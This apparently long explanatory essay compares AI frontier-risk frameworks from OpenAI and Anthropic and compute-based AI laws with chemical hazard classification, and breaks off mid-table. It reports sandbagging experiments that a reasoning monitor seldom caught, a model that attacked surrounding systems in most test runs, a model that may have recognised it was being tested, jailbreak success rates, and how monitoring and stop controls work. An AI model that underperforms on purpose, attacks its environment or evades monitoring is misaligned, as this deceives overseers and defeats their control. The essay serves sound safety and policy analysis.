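OpenAI tracks an ability only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A risk is severe if it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

Once a harm passes this test, its severity no longer affects the level. An attack that could kill 5,000 people and one that could kill five million both qualify, and a model's level doesn't show which it might enable. OpenAI describes the harms it has in mind, including millions of deaths for Critical biological abilities, but it doesn't use these descriptions to assign a grade.

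The "net new" test has no real counterpart in chemical classification. OpenAI asks whether somebody could already cause the same harm, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of 2021. A toxicologist doesn't give a poison a lower hazard rating because a worse one is already on sale. The test makes sense for a company deciding where to focus its effort, but it makes a rating that seems to describe only the model depend partly on what else is available.

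OpenAI also dropped a category under the entry tests. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion didn't fit its criteria for severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions across society. It said it would still address political manipulation through its product rules and investigations of misuse.

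Critics disagreed about whether OpenAI should have dropped persuasion. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* argues that society could not be expected to cope with the extreme persuasion that the first version had called Critical, and that a company should track risks long before they become problems. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, which is otherwise quite critical, supports dropping persuasion. OpenAI has a second list for abilities that don't meet the criteria for its first but might matter later, such as help with nuclear weapons, and could have put persuasion there. Harmful manipulation returned in May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) included it in a separate document written to meet Californian and EU law.

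### From "cannot rule out" to release

A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, with no human help, it can produce "functional zero-day exploits" of every severity for "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and a hardened system is one with strong defences. A model also reaches this level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal.

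On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra. Like an IARC group, the announcement described the evidence, but OpenAI also took precautions. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened the protection of its weights. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

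The framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level. In 2025 it had specified none, a gap that *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out at the time. OpenAI therefore had to write the standard when it already had the model. Development slowed, but some Astra training continued under the new controls, so it is debatable whether this counts as a halt. The framework doesn't explain whether the rule applies to a model that is only suspected of being Critical, or who would judge whether the new safeguards were good enough to resume development.

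OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave more detail on 18 August. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. Its new monitoring system used detectors that read a model's internal activity as it produced each fragment of text. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

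OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. On 3 September, it released Astra, which its *Safety overview* (2026) calls "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed". The whole process took 27 days.

A pause of a few weeks is a real setback for a company in a race, but it may improve safety only a little. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, an outside review, notes that OpenAI began training a newer model on 28 August. By 5 September that model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. If a few days of training can produce a model well ahead of Astra, a pause of a few weeks gives people little time to prepare.

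### The evidence for Critical

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, cites, among other evidence, Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a public benchmark on turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the score was inflated because the model had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to use the flaw it had been given and succeeded by recalling a different published one.

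OpenAI therefore built a newer internal set from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered two previously unknown flaws during the test. Those two discoveries are better evidence than the perfect score, because Astra couldn't have learned about the flaws from its training data.

Experts at OpenAI also asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser and the core of an operating system without any hints, and it succeeded at both. It first broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the version they had supplied lacked some of the normal protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official release.

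Irregular, an outside security company, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts had let Astra run up to 64 helper agents, so the two groups may have differed in how intensively they tested the model.

On a strict reading, Astra arguably didn't meet the definition of Critical. One browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems, and the outside tester's result is evidence against the rating. OpenAI made a judgement from all the evidence, as the framework allows. The outside review ridicules the perfect score but accepts the classification. That seems right, because wrongly calling Astra High could have left a very capable hacking tool with weaker safeguards, which is worse than OpenAI losing some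 time and computing power to a mistaken Critical rating.

OpenAI rated Astra High in biology and chemistry, and below High in self-improvement. The biology tests show that a safeguard can hide a hazard. On 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below the 80% that OpenAI treats as a warning sign. But Astra had refused to answer many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted those refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90%. Counting them this way probably overstates what Astra knows, but it is the safer choice for a level meant to grade ability, because somebody may find a way around the refusals.

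A model could also hide its ability by doing badly on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on one test and conceal it, a monitor reading the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did this covertly. This is a problem for the finding that Astra is below High in self-improvement, but it hardly weakens the finding that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity, since a model can't fake a working attack.

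### A dangerous model with restricted access

The benchmark results that OpenAI published on 1 September came from Astra with "Daybreak Blue" access, a tier for vetted security professionals, rather than the default product. Astra completed 92% of requests to write a demonstration exploit with Daybreak Blue access, compared with 2.4% with default access. OpenAI also planned to give a small group of testers its most advanced cybersecurity abilities before extending access through Daybreak Blue.

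OpenAI's capability levels grade hazard. Severity determines only whether OpenAI tracks an ability at all, and safeguards and access tiers limit exposure. Because OpenAI treats the three separately, a model in the top class could go on general sale.

Chemical law often works like this. Methanol keeps its skull and crossbones in a factory that handles it safely, and a waterworks can use chlorine even though it is classified as hazardous. Separating the classification from the decision about use also makes it easier for a developer to be honest. If Critical had meant a permanent ban, OpenAI would have had a strong incentive to argue about the word "many" and to quote Irregular's result. It lost only a few weeks and some computing power because of the classification, so it could be strict with itself.

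But a user who gets past Astra's refusals and filters gets the full-strength model, so the default product is not much like a diluted poison. On OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cybersecurity requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 20 times would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once.

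That calculation overstates the danger because it ignores the other safeguards. Separate systems block harmful answers, and OpenAI can restrict or ban accounts that keep trying to get them. Four outside companies tested the combined defences and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own searches found some jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and it says it has dealt with them.

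The evidence that Astra won't misbehave on its own is harder to interpret. OpenAI built a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, that gave models the chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs and Astra never did. The outside review calls the sudden drop to zero alarming, because Astra may have recognised that it was being tested. Zero is surely better than 56%, but it is weak evidence of what Astra would do if it thought nobody was checking. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but didn't test whether it does so.

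Releasing a Critical model doesn't by itself make the class meaningless, but the vague duty attached to the class is a more serious problem. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what that means in practice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues in reply that the phrase would suit any dangerous level equally well, and that OpenAI never states how sure it has to be. A methanol supplier can look up the exact words for the label, but OpenAI's framework gives no figures for safeguards in advance. OpenAI sets a target for each safeguard when it plans a release, so an outsider who knows only that Astra is Critical can't work out how well protected it should be.

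### Who decides

OpenAI wrote the definitions, ran most of the tests and judged the results. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership (the chief executive or someone the chief executive chooses) appoints the group's members, makes the final decision and can act without the group. A board committee oversees this process, and the board can reverse a decision. For Astra, the group made its recommendation and the leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient.

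The arrangement below that level is in dispute. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that at the end of July, about a week before the Astra announcement, OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said that the leaders for each area of risk report to its head of safety. Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

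Outsiders are involved mostly at OpenAI's invitation. Under the framework, the company brings in independent testers if it thinks a release warrants them and they are available. The first version promised audits by qualified third parties, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* accuses the company of ignoring that promise. The newer wording is weaker but perhaps more honest. The framework gives no one a power like that of a government inspector, who can turn up at a toxicology laboratory and ask for the raw data.

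The Astra decision is some evidence that OpenAI's process can reach conclusions the company doesn't want. OpenAI announced a problem before it was sure there was one, delayed a valuable product and published Irregular's less dramatic findings. But calling a model Critical advertises how capable it is, and security companies are potential customers. A better test of the process would be a model that OpenAI judged too dangerous to release for a year.

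### The competitor clause

OpenAI may also lower its requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and it accepts three conditions:

- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly.
- OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's, and it must share information to support that claim.

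The reasoning is that safeguards on one model do less good when attackers can use another. If anyone can download an equally capable hacking model, a strict filter on Astra mainly inconveniences honest users. The clause changes only the duties, not the hazard level, so a Critical model would still be called Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* partly supports the clause, because publicly admitting to reduced safeguards is better than quietly reducing them, but it doesn't trust OpenAI to stay ahead of the rival.

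The weakness is that the least careful developer sets the minimum standard. OpenAI has to be safer than the rival, but being slightly safer could be enough. Judging each release by what it adds can also hide the total risk. When five poorly guarded models already exist, a sixth may add little risk, and the same will be true of a seventh. Similarly, sixty importers can each stay under a REACH threshold that their combined tonnage far exceeds.

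OpenAI justified Astra's release by the strength of its safeguards and did not rely on this clause. But under a less conspicuous provision of the framework, the advisory group considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. That provision does not separately require OpenAI to announce how much the baseline affected the decision, so a rival's carelessness could influence a release without OpenAI invoking the clause.

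### Changes after Astra

In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Astra reached Critical before that update, and the system card in September still used the 2025 definition. On 18 August OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards across training and release, and to reflect what future models could do. Constantin describes this as a rewrite of a document that no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building.

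The changes OpenAI has announced since then concern exposure. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that on 18 November the company published safeguards for research, internal use and external use. Training now takes place without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway. For research, OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. The Hugging Face breach was possible because an unmonitored model had a route to the internet, so these measures address a known failure, whatever level OpenAI assigns to the next model.

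## Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and their replacement

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, about three months before OpenAI's framework. It was the first policy of this kind, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Centre for the Governance of AI). The policy began as a set of numbered levels with safeguards attached, much like chemical hazard categories. In February 2026 Anthropic largely replaced the levels with written arguments about risk.

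### Levels borrowed from biology laboratories

Anthropic modelled its levels on the four biosafety levels for laboratories that handle microbes. At level 1, staff can work with baker's yeast on an open bench. At level 4, which covers viruses such as Ebola, they may have to wear sealed suits with their own air supply.

Anthropic's version was the AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-1 covered systems with no meaningful potential for catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered models with early signs of dangerous abilities, such as one whose weapons advice was unreliable or no better than a search engine's. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or showed a limited ability to act on its own. Each level required safeguards on the released product and on the model's weights, and Anthropic committed to pause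 if it couldn't put them in place in time. Anthropic (2026) calls these "if-then" commitments. The company defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail, but left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined because it couldn't yet tell what such models would need.

Biologists assign each microbe a risk group and each laboratory a biosafety level. The two often match, but the level also depends on the work. A clinic can test blood for HIV at level 2, while a laboratory that grows concentrated virus needs level 3. Anthropic at first used "AI Safety Level" (ASL) for both models and safeguards. In October 2024, version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy kept the term for safeguards only and introduced separate capability thresholds, which brought the policy closer to the biosafety system it was based on.

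Version 2.0 also made the policy less rigid. Instead of relying on tests specified in advance, Anthropic had to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. The interval between full evaluations grew from three months to six. Anthropic disclosed that it had recently missed the three-month deadline by three days, and said the short interval had led to rushed testing. Version 2.1, in March 2025, dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next level before building models at the current one.

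### Activating ASL-3 as a precaution

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, its first use of that level. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed this threshold, though it had not established that it had. OpenAI reasoned in much the same way about Astra fifteen months later.

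Anthropic had described its plans for the product safeguards in October 2024. They had four layers:

- Access controls, which allow looser safeguards for vetted users such as safety testers.
- Classifiers, separate AI models that read requests and answers as they appear and block dangerous ones.
- Slower monitoring, in which a cheap model scans conversations and passes suspicious ones to a stronger model.
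- A rapid response to newly discovered jailbreaks, including retraining the classifiers.

All four act on exposure. They were also affordable (Anthropic later said that it had implemented ASL-3 "at reasonable costs"), which made it fairly easy to be cautious. A developer can install a filter while it waits for better evidence, but acting before the evidence is clear is much harder if the next level could halt its business.

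### The insider exclusion

Eight days before the release, Anthropic changed a footnote on who the ASL-3 security standard had to protect against. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic therefore no longer had to show it could stop a skilled employee from stealing the weights, whether that employee acted alone or for a foreign government.

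Anthropic called the revision minor. It argued that the weapons danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (one technique that defeats the safeguards on almost any request) than through theft. It also argued that few employees could steal the weights. For its threshold on automated AI research, Anthropic was worried about a model sabotaging the company from inside, a risk that had little to do with stolen weights.

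A less charitable reading is that Anthropic expected to miss its standard and lowered it just before the standard applied. The company's argument is plausible but incomplete. A thief who posted the weights online would also give large numbers of people a model without safeguards, and Anthropic couldn't fix that by retraining a classifier. The argument would have been about as good in October 2024, so it doesn't explain why Anthropic made the change when it did.

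Nobody outside Anthropic can tell which reading is right, and the policy does little to help, because it lets the company publish a new version as late as the day it takes effect. A rule that weaker standards can't apply to any model released within, say, six months of the change would remove most of the suspicion and do little harm when the change is sound.

### Why Anthropic gave up the levels

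Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, was a complete rewrite that dropped the implied promise to pause.

One reason was that thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous" than Anthropic expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests it could run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. A large laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time it finished. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but "we can't rule it out" is weak evidence for that purpose.

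The other main reason was competition. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Some of the higher safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research institute RAND describes a security level, SL5, meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states, and says it is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose.

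Williams and Freund also argue that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because crossing it would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. Chemical firms have the same incentive to dispute a classification that leads to a ban.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. To guard against its models helping with novel weapons, for example, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of its models. Its recommendation to the industry is much stricter and would probably require security around RAND's SL4, which is meant to stop theft by states. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. Between its own plans and those recommendations is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a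 list of public, non-binding goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company completed one of these goals in October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was an internal system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as the outside hackers Anthropic pays.

Reactions to the rewrite differed mostly over how binding the old promise had been. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on in making important decisions. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might do so if rivals didn't make similar commitments. But he concedes that it was easy to get the impression that the promise was more binding than that.

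Williams and Freund started out rather negative and became more positive. They think dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse. However, they had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They seem right about the pause, but their argument doesn't explain why Anthropic retained so few of its less demanding promises. Williams and Freund suggest some it could have made, such as minimum spending on safety goals or board approval before it releases very capable models.

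### Risk Reports

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some that it uses only internally. Each report describes what the models can do, which safeguards are in place, how much risk remains, and why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic has since proposed that the law should require such reports from developers at least every six months (Anthropic, 2026).

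The reports are close to the safety cases that engineers write. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, the section on misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, rests on eight numbered claims. One is that severe misalignment that shows up everywhere in a model's behaviour, and that Anthropic hasn't noticed, is very unlikely. Four smaller claims support it:

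- Earlier Anthropic models suggest that it is unlikely.
- Experiments in which researchers deliberately tried to train misaligned models suggest that it is somewhat unlikely.
- The training that these particular models received is somewhat unlikely to have caused it.
- Tests of the models' behaviour make it unlikely.

Other claims cover what happens if this one is wrong, such as whether monitoring would prevent a catastrophe. A reader can reject one claim and see what is left of the argument, which isn't possible with the label "ASL-3" alone. The drawback is length, as the August report runs to 186 pages, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of it.

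Risk Reports can also record a failure that a hazard level would not reflect. For eleven months, Anthropic had no biological-weapons classifiers on its models' conversations with contractors. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) puts the number of unfiltered exchanges at 133 million. After finding the gap, the company raised its February assessment of the risk from known weapons, but still rated it no higher than "low". The models were no more capable than before, so the change came entirely from exposure. According to a summary on the investment site Webull, Anthropic found no evidence of misuse.

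Anthropic largely chooses who reviews its risk reports. It must get an outside review when a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that a reader would need to judge the conclusion, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's board, asks for one. It has commissioned reviews before it had to, and the reviewers have disagreed with it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February report didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers the August report. The reviewers state that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

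### What the threshold table grades

The new policy still has thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July, lists four under the heading "Capability or usage threshold". The word "usage" matters, because some of the rows depend on more than the model:

| Threshold | What the model can do | User or setting | How bad the harm is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly helps people make or obtain weapons and use them | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
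| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Replaces scarce, world-leading specialists | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Has a moderate ability to pursue goals on its own and deceive people | People rely on it heavily, and it has extensive access to sensitive assets | Sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a global catastrophe |
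| Automated research | Replaces all Anthropic's researchers and research engineers, or AI-driven progress doubles | Costs within a factor of five, for the first route | Threats to international security or the balance of power |

The two weapons rows grade hazard for a specified hypothetical user and above a minimum severity. They don't count actual exposure, so a model that nobody could access would still cross the first threshold if it could help a science graduate make a nerve agent. Each row combines the model's ability, the user's skill and the severity of the harm into one yes-or-no question. If a model falls short, the row doesn't show whether its advice is poor, whether only experts could follow it, or whether the resulting weapon would kill too few people.

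Compared with the row above it, the novel-weapons row assumes a more skilled user, a new kind of weapon and a larger disaster, so it is not simply a higher grade. A model that was very good at designing toxins but very bad at teaching beginners could cross the second threshold without crossing the first. The novel-weapons row also uses a baseline, which is whether a team would need to recruit one of a few hundred specialists in a world with only the AI models of 2023.

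The misalignment row includes actual exposure. A model that is moderately good at deception is below the threshold if it answers customers' questions about parcels, but may be above it if it helps to train its successor. Anthropic could therefore cross the threshold by giving the same model more access, and go back below it by removing that access. This resembles the Seveso rules, which combine a hazard category with the amount on site. It seems the most sensible of the four rows for a risk that depends so heavily on where the model is used, though it requires someone to keep track of every new use.

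The row covers only what the model could do if it aimed to commit sabotage, not whether it is inclined to do so. Evidence about the model's inclinations comes later, in the argument that the risk is acceptable.

The first route in the automated-research row measures ability and price, so cheaper computing could push a model over the threshold even if its skills stayed the same. The second route describes how fast a company's technology is improving, which depends on the model but also on how widely the company's staff use AI and what else they change.

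Anthropic also uses severity to decide which dangers to include in its table. It reserves "catastrophic" for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and deals with statutory definitions in separate documents. Version 3.0 removed radiological and nuclear weapons, along with references to cyber operations, which had never been a formal category. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds it odd to leave out cyberattacks, even if they aren't catastrophic enough alone. OpenAI sets a lower bar for severe harm, which helps explain why a model could reach the top of OpenAI's scale for its hacking ability, while Anthropic's table has no row for hacking.

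### A research threshold that kept changing

Anthropic has revised its threshold for automated research several times as its models approached it. Until February 2026, the lower of two thresholds was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk of misalignment. On 10 February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed the threshold.

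Anthropic had published a report on Opus 4.6's potential for sabotage anyway, so it avoided little work on that model. But the only remaining threshold was the higher one, for AI that could compress two years of progress into one. In April, version 3.1 clarified that this meant doubling the progress of AI capabilities, not doubling researchers' productivity, which would probably happen sooner. In July, version 3.4 added that steady or slowing progress wouldn't count, even if it was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI.

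Suppose the pace of progress would have halved as other improvements ran out, but AI systems doing research kept it steady. The pace would be double what it would have been without them, yet Anthropic would be below the threshold. The company's reason is that the threshold should detect runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace may stay steady. This reasoning is coherent, but the change also makes the threshold harder to reach, and it took effect a week before 15 July, the date the August report covered.

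In the policy's example of doubling, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined gain of 9-fold. Doubling the rate of progress packs two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. The public August report put the acceleration below a factor of 2. METR, which saw the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. At that rate, the gain in the policy's example would be about 76-fold instead of 81-fold.

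METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private report also called it plausible that the overall acceleration exceeded 2. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR's later estimate was again about 2, with a range from 1.3 to 3. In the policy's example, that range corresponds to gains from 17-fold to 729-fold. Such an imprecise measurement cannot show which side of the threshold a company is on, just as a rat test cannot distinguish 299 mg/kg from 301.

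On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found the statement in a share prospectus but no separate announcement on the company's website. On 9 November, Anthropic had written in its safety report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model didn't appear to meet the threshold. The two statements can both be true because the policy lets the company act on what it expects. Acting on expectations is useful because by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind that progress is already finished.

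The declaration is evidence against the most cynical reading of the earlier changes, since a company determined never to cross the threshold could easily have found a reason to wait. The declaration also supports Williams and Freund's point about incentives, because crossing no longer implied a pause. Anthropic now has to carry out plans such as keeping and analysing records of all its critical development work.

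It is less clear whether the declaration triggers an outside review. The policy requires one for heavily redacted reports on "highly capable" models, meaning models that cross this threshold. Anthropic declared that its rate of progress had crossed the threshold, but named no model. METR had already carried out a voluntary assessment with extensive access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could publish its conclusions, but readers can't check most of the reasoning behind them.

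### Risk relative to competitors

The first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2 widened this to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund call this an escape clause and note that it made every commitment conditional in principle. The current policy starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them in certain situations, whereas the old one started from strong safeguards that Anthropic could weaken if rivals were careless.

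Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, for as long as it keeps a significant lead. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that *all* competitors that have or will soon have such a model have contained the risk and its own safeguards are worse than theirs. Neither promise applies in the most likely situation, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless or secretive. Anthropic separately promises to match a rival's better safeguards if doing so is no more burdensome than it was for the rival, but this doesn't require a delay.

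Anthropic is more open than OpenAI about relying on comparisons with the risk others already pose. Its Risk Reports must state the absolute risk, even if a model adds little to it. If the industry's overall risk is high and the comparison is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. These rules make it harder to obscure a large total risk by citing a model's small contribution, but they don't reduce the total.

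Version 3.1 states explicitly that Anthropic can still pause voluntarily. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and said that no incident had prompted the delay. Critics who expected version 3.0 to end all pauses were therefore wrong. But nothing in the current thresholds determines when this pause should end, whereas the old policy tied a pause to safeguards that Anthropic had named in advance.

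## Thresholds in AI law: training compute and severity

Anthropic reworded its research threshold several times as its models approached it. Laws are harder for a company to reword, and the main AI laws start from the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which leaves little room for judgement.

### What the laws count

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
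| Training compute | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
| Developer's yearly revenue | No test | More than $500 million, for the heavier duties | Same as California |
| Severity of harm | Large-scale effects, with no figure | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Same as California |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
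| Duties begin | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The EU presumes that a model above its training-compute threshold poses "systemic risk". The developer must then test the model, including with adversarial attacks, and assess and reduce the risks (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, 2026). A developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities (Third Way, *What Are Frontier AI Models*). Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission could start imposing fines in August 2026.

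The compute threshold in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" rather than creating a presumption, so a model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations is not one, however dangerous it is. Any developer of a frontier model must publish basic facts about it, such as its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Only developers with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and only they face the civil penalty. A start-up with billions in investment and $400 million in revenue could therefore train the largest model in the world without publishing any assessment of its dangers.

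New York's law was originally broader. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment replaced a test of how much a developer spent on computing with California's revenue test, and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to the present figures. The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), is stricter than California's in some ways, giving developers 72 hours to report an incident and allowing a new office in the state's financial regulator to demand further disclosures.

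Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California passed two laws on AI auditing in 2026, but neither requires developers to undergo an audit (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). Which companies California's rules should cover is still unsettled, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the design choices that will shape the state's approach for years.

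### Compute and tonnage

A developer can work out its training compute before it switches on a single chip. Suppose it plans to run 20,000 chips for 100 days, and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. The total is

20,000 × (4 × 10^14) × 8,640,000 seconds ≈ 6.9 × 10^25 operations

This run would cross the EU's threshold but not California's, which it would take about 145 days to reach. An importer can similarly use its order book to predict its yearly tonnage under REACH.

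Legislators settled for training compute largely because dangerous abilities are much harder to predict. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell early and simply that the law covers them, and whether outsiders can check. Training compute does well on the first two criteria and reasonably well on the third, since a large run needs a data centre that is hard to hide. A test of whether a model can help a novice make a weapon does badly on all three. The department can only recommend changes, so the Legislature would have to pass any new threshold.

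Training compute, like tonnage, is a poor proxy for harm. The compute thresholds are the same whatever a model has learned, just as the American 10-ton air-pollution threshold is the same for methanol and mercury. Both state laws also cover only models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. A model trained only on viral genomes would therefore probably fall outside them at any size, even if it were more useful to a weapon-maker than a general chatbot.

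### The same ability with less training

A fixed compute line gets easier to stay under as training methods improve. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from a free-market think tank that mostly likes the law, puts the doubling time for algorithmic efficiency at 16 months. That figure is uncertain, but it is good enough for an illustration. The compute needed to match an older model is then

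compute needed = original compute / 2^(months since / 16)

For a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, this gives:

| Months later | Operations needed to match it | Above California's line? | Above the EU's line? |
|---|---|---|---|
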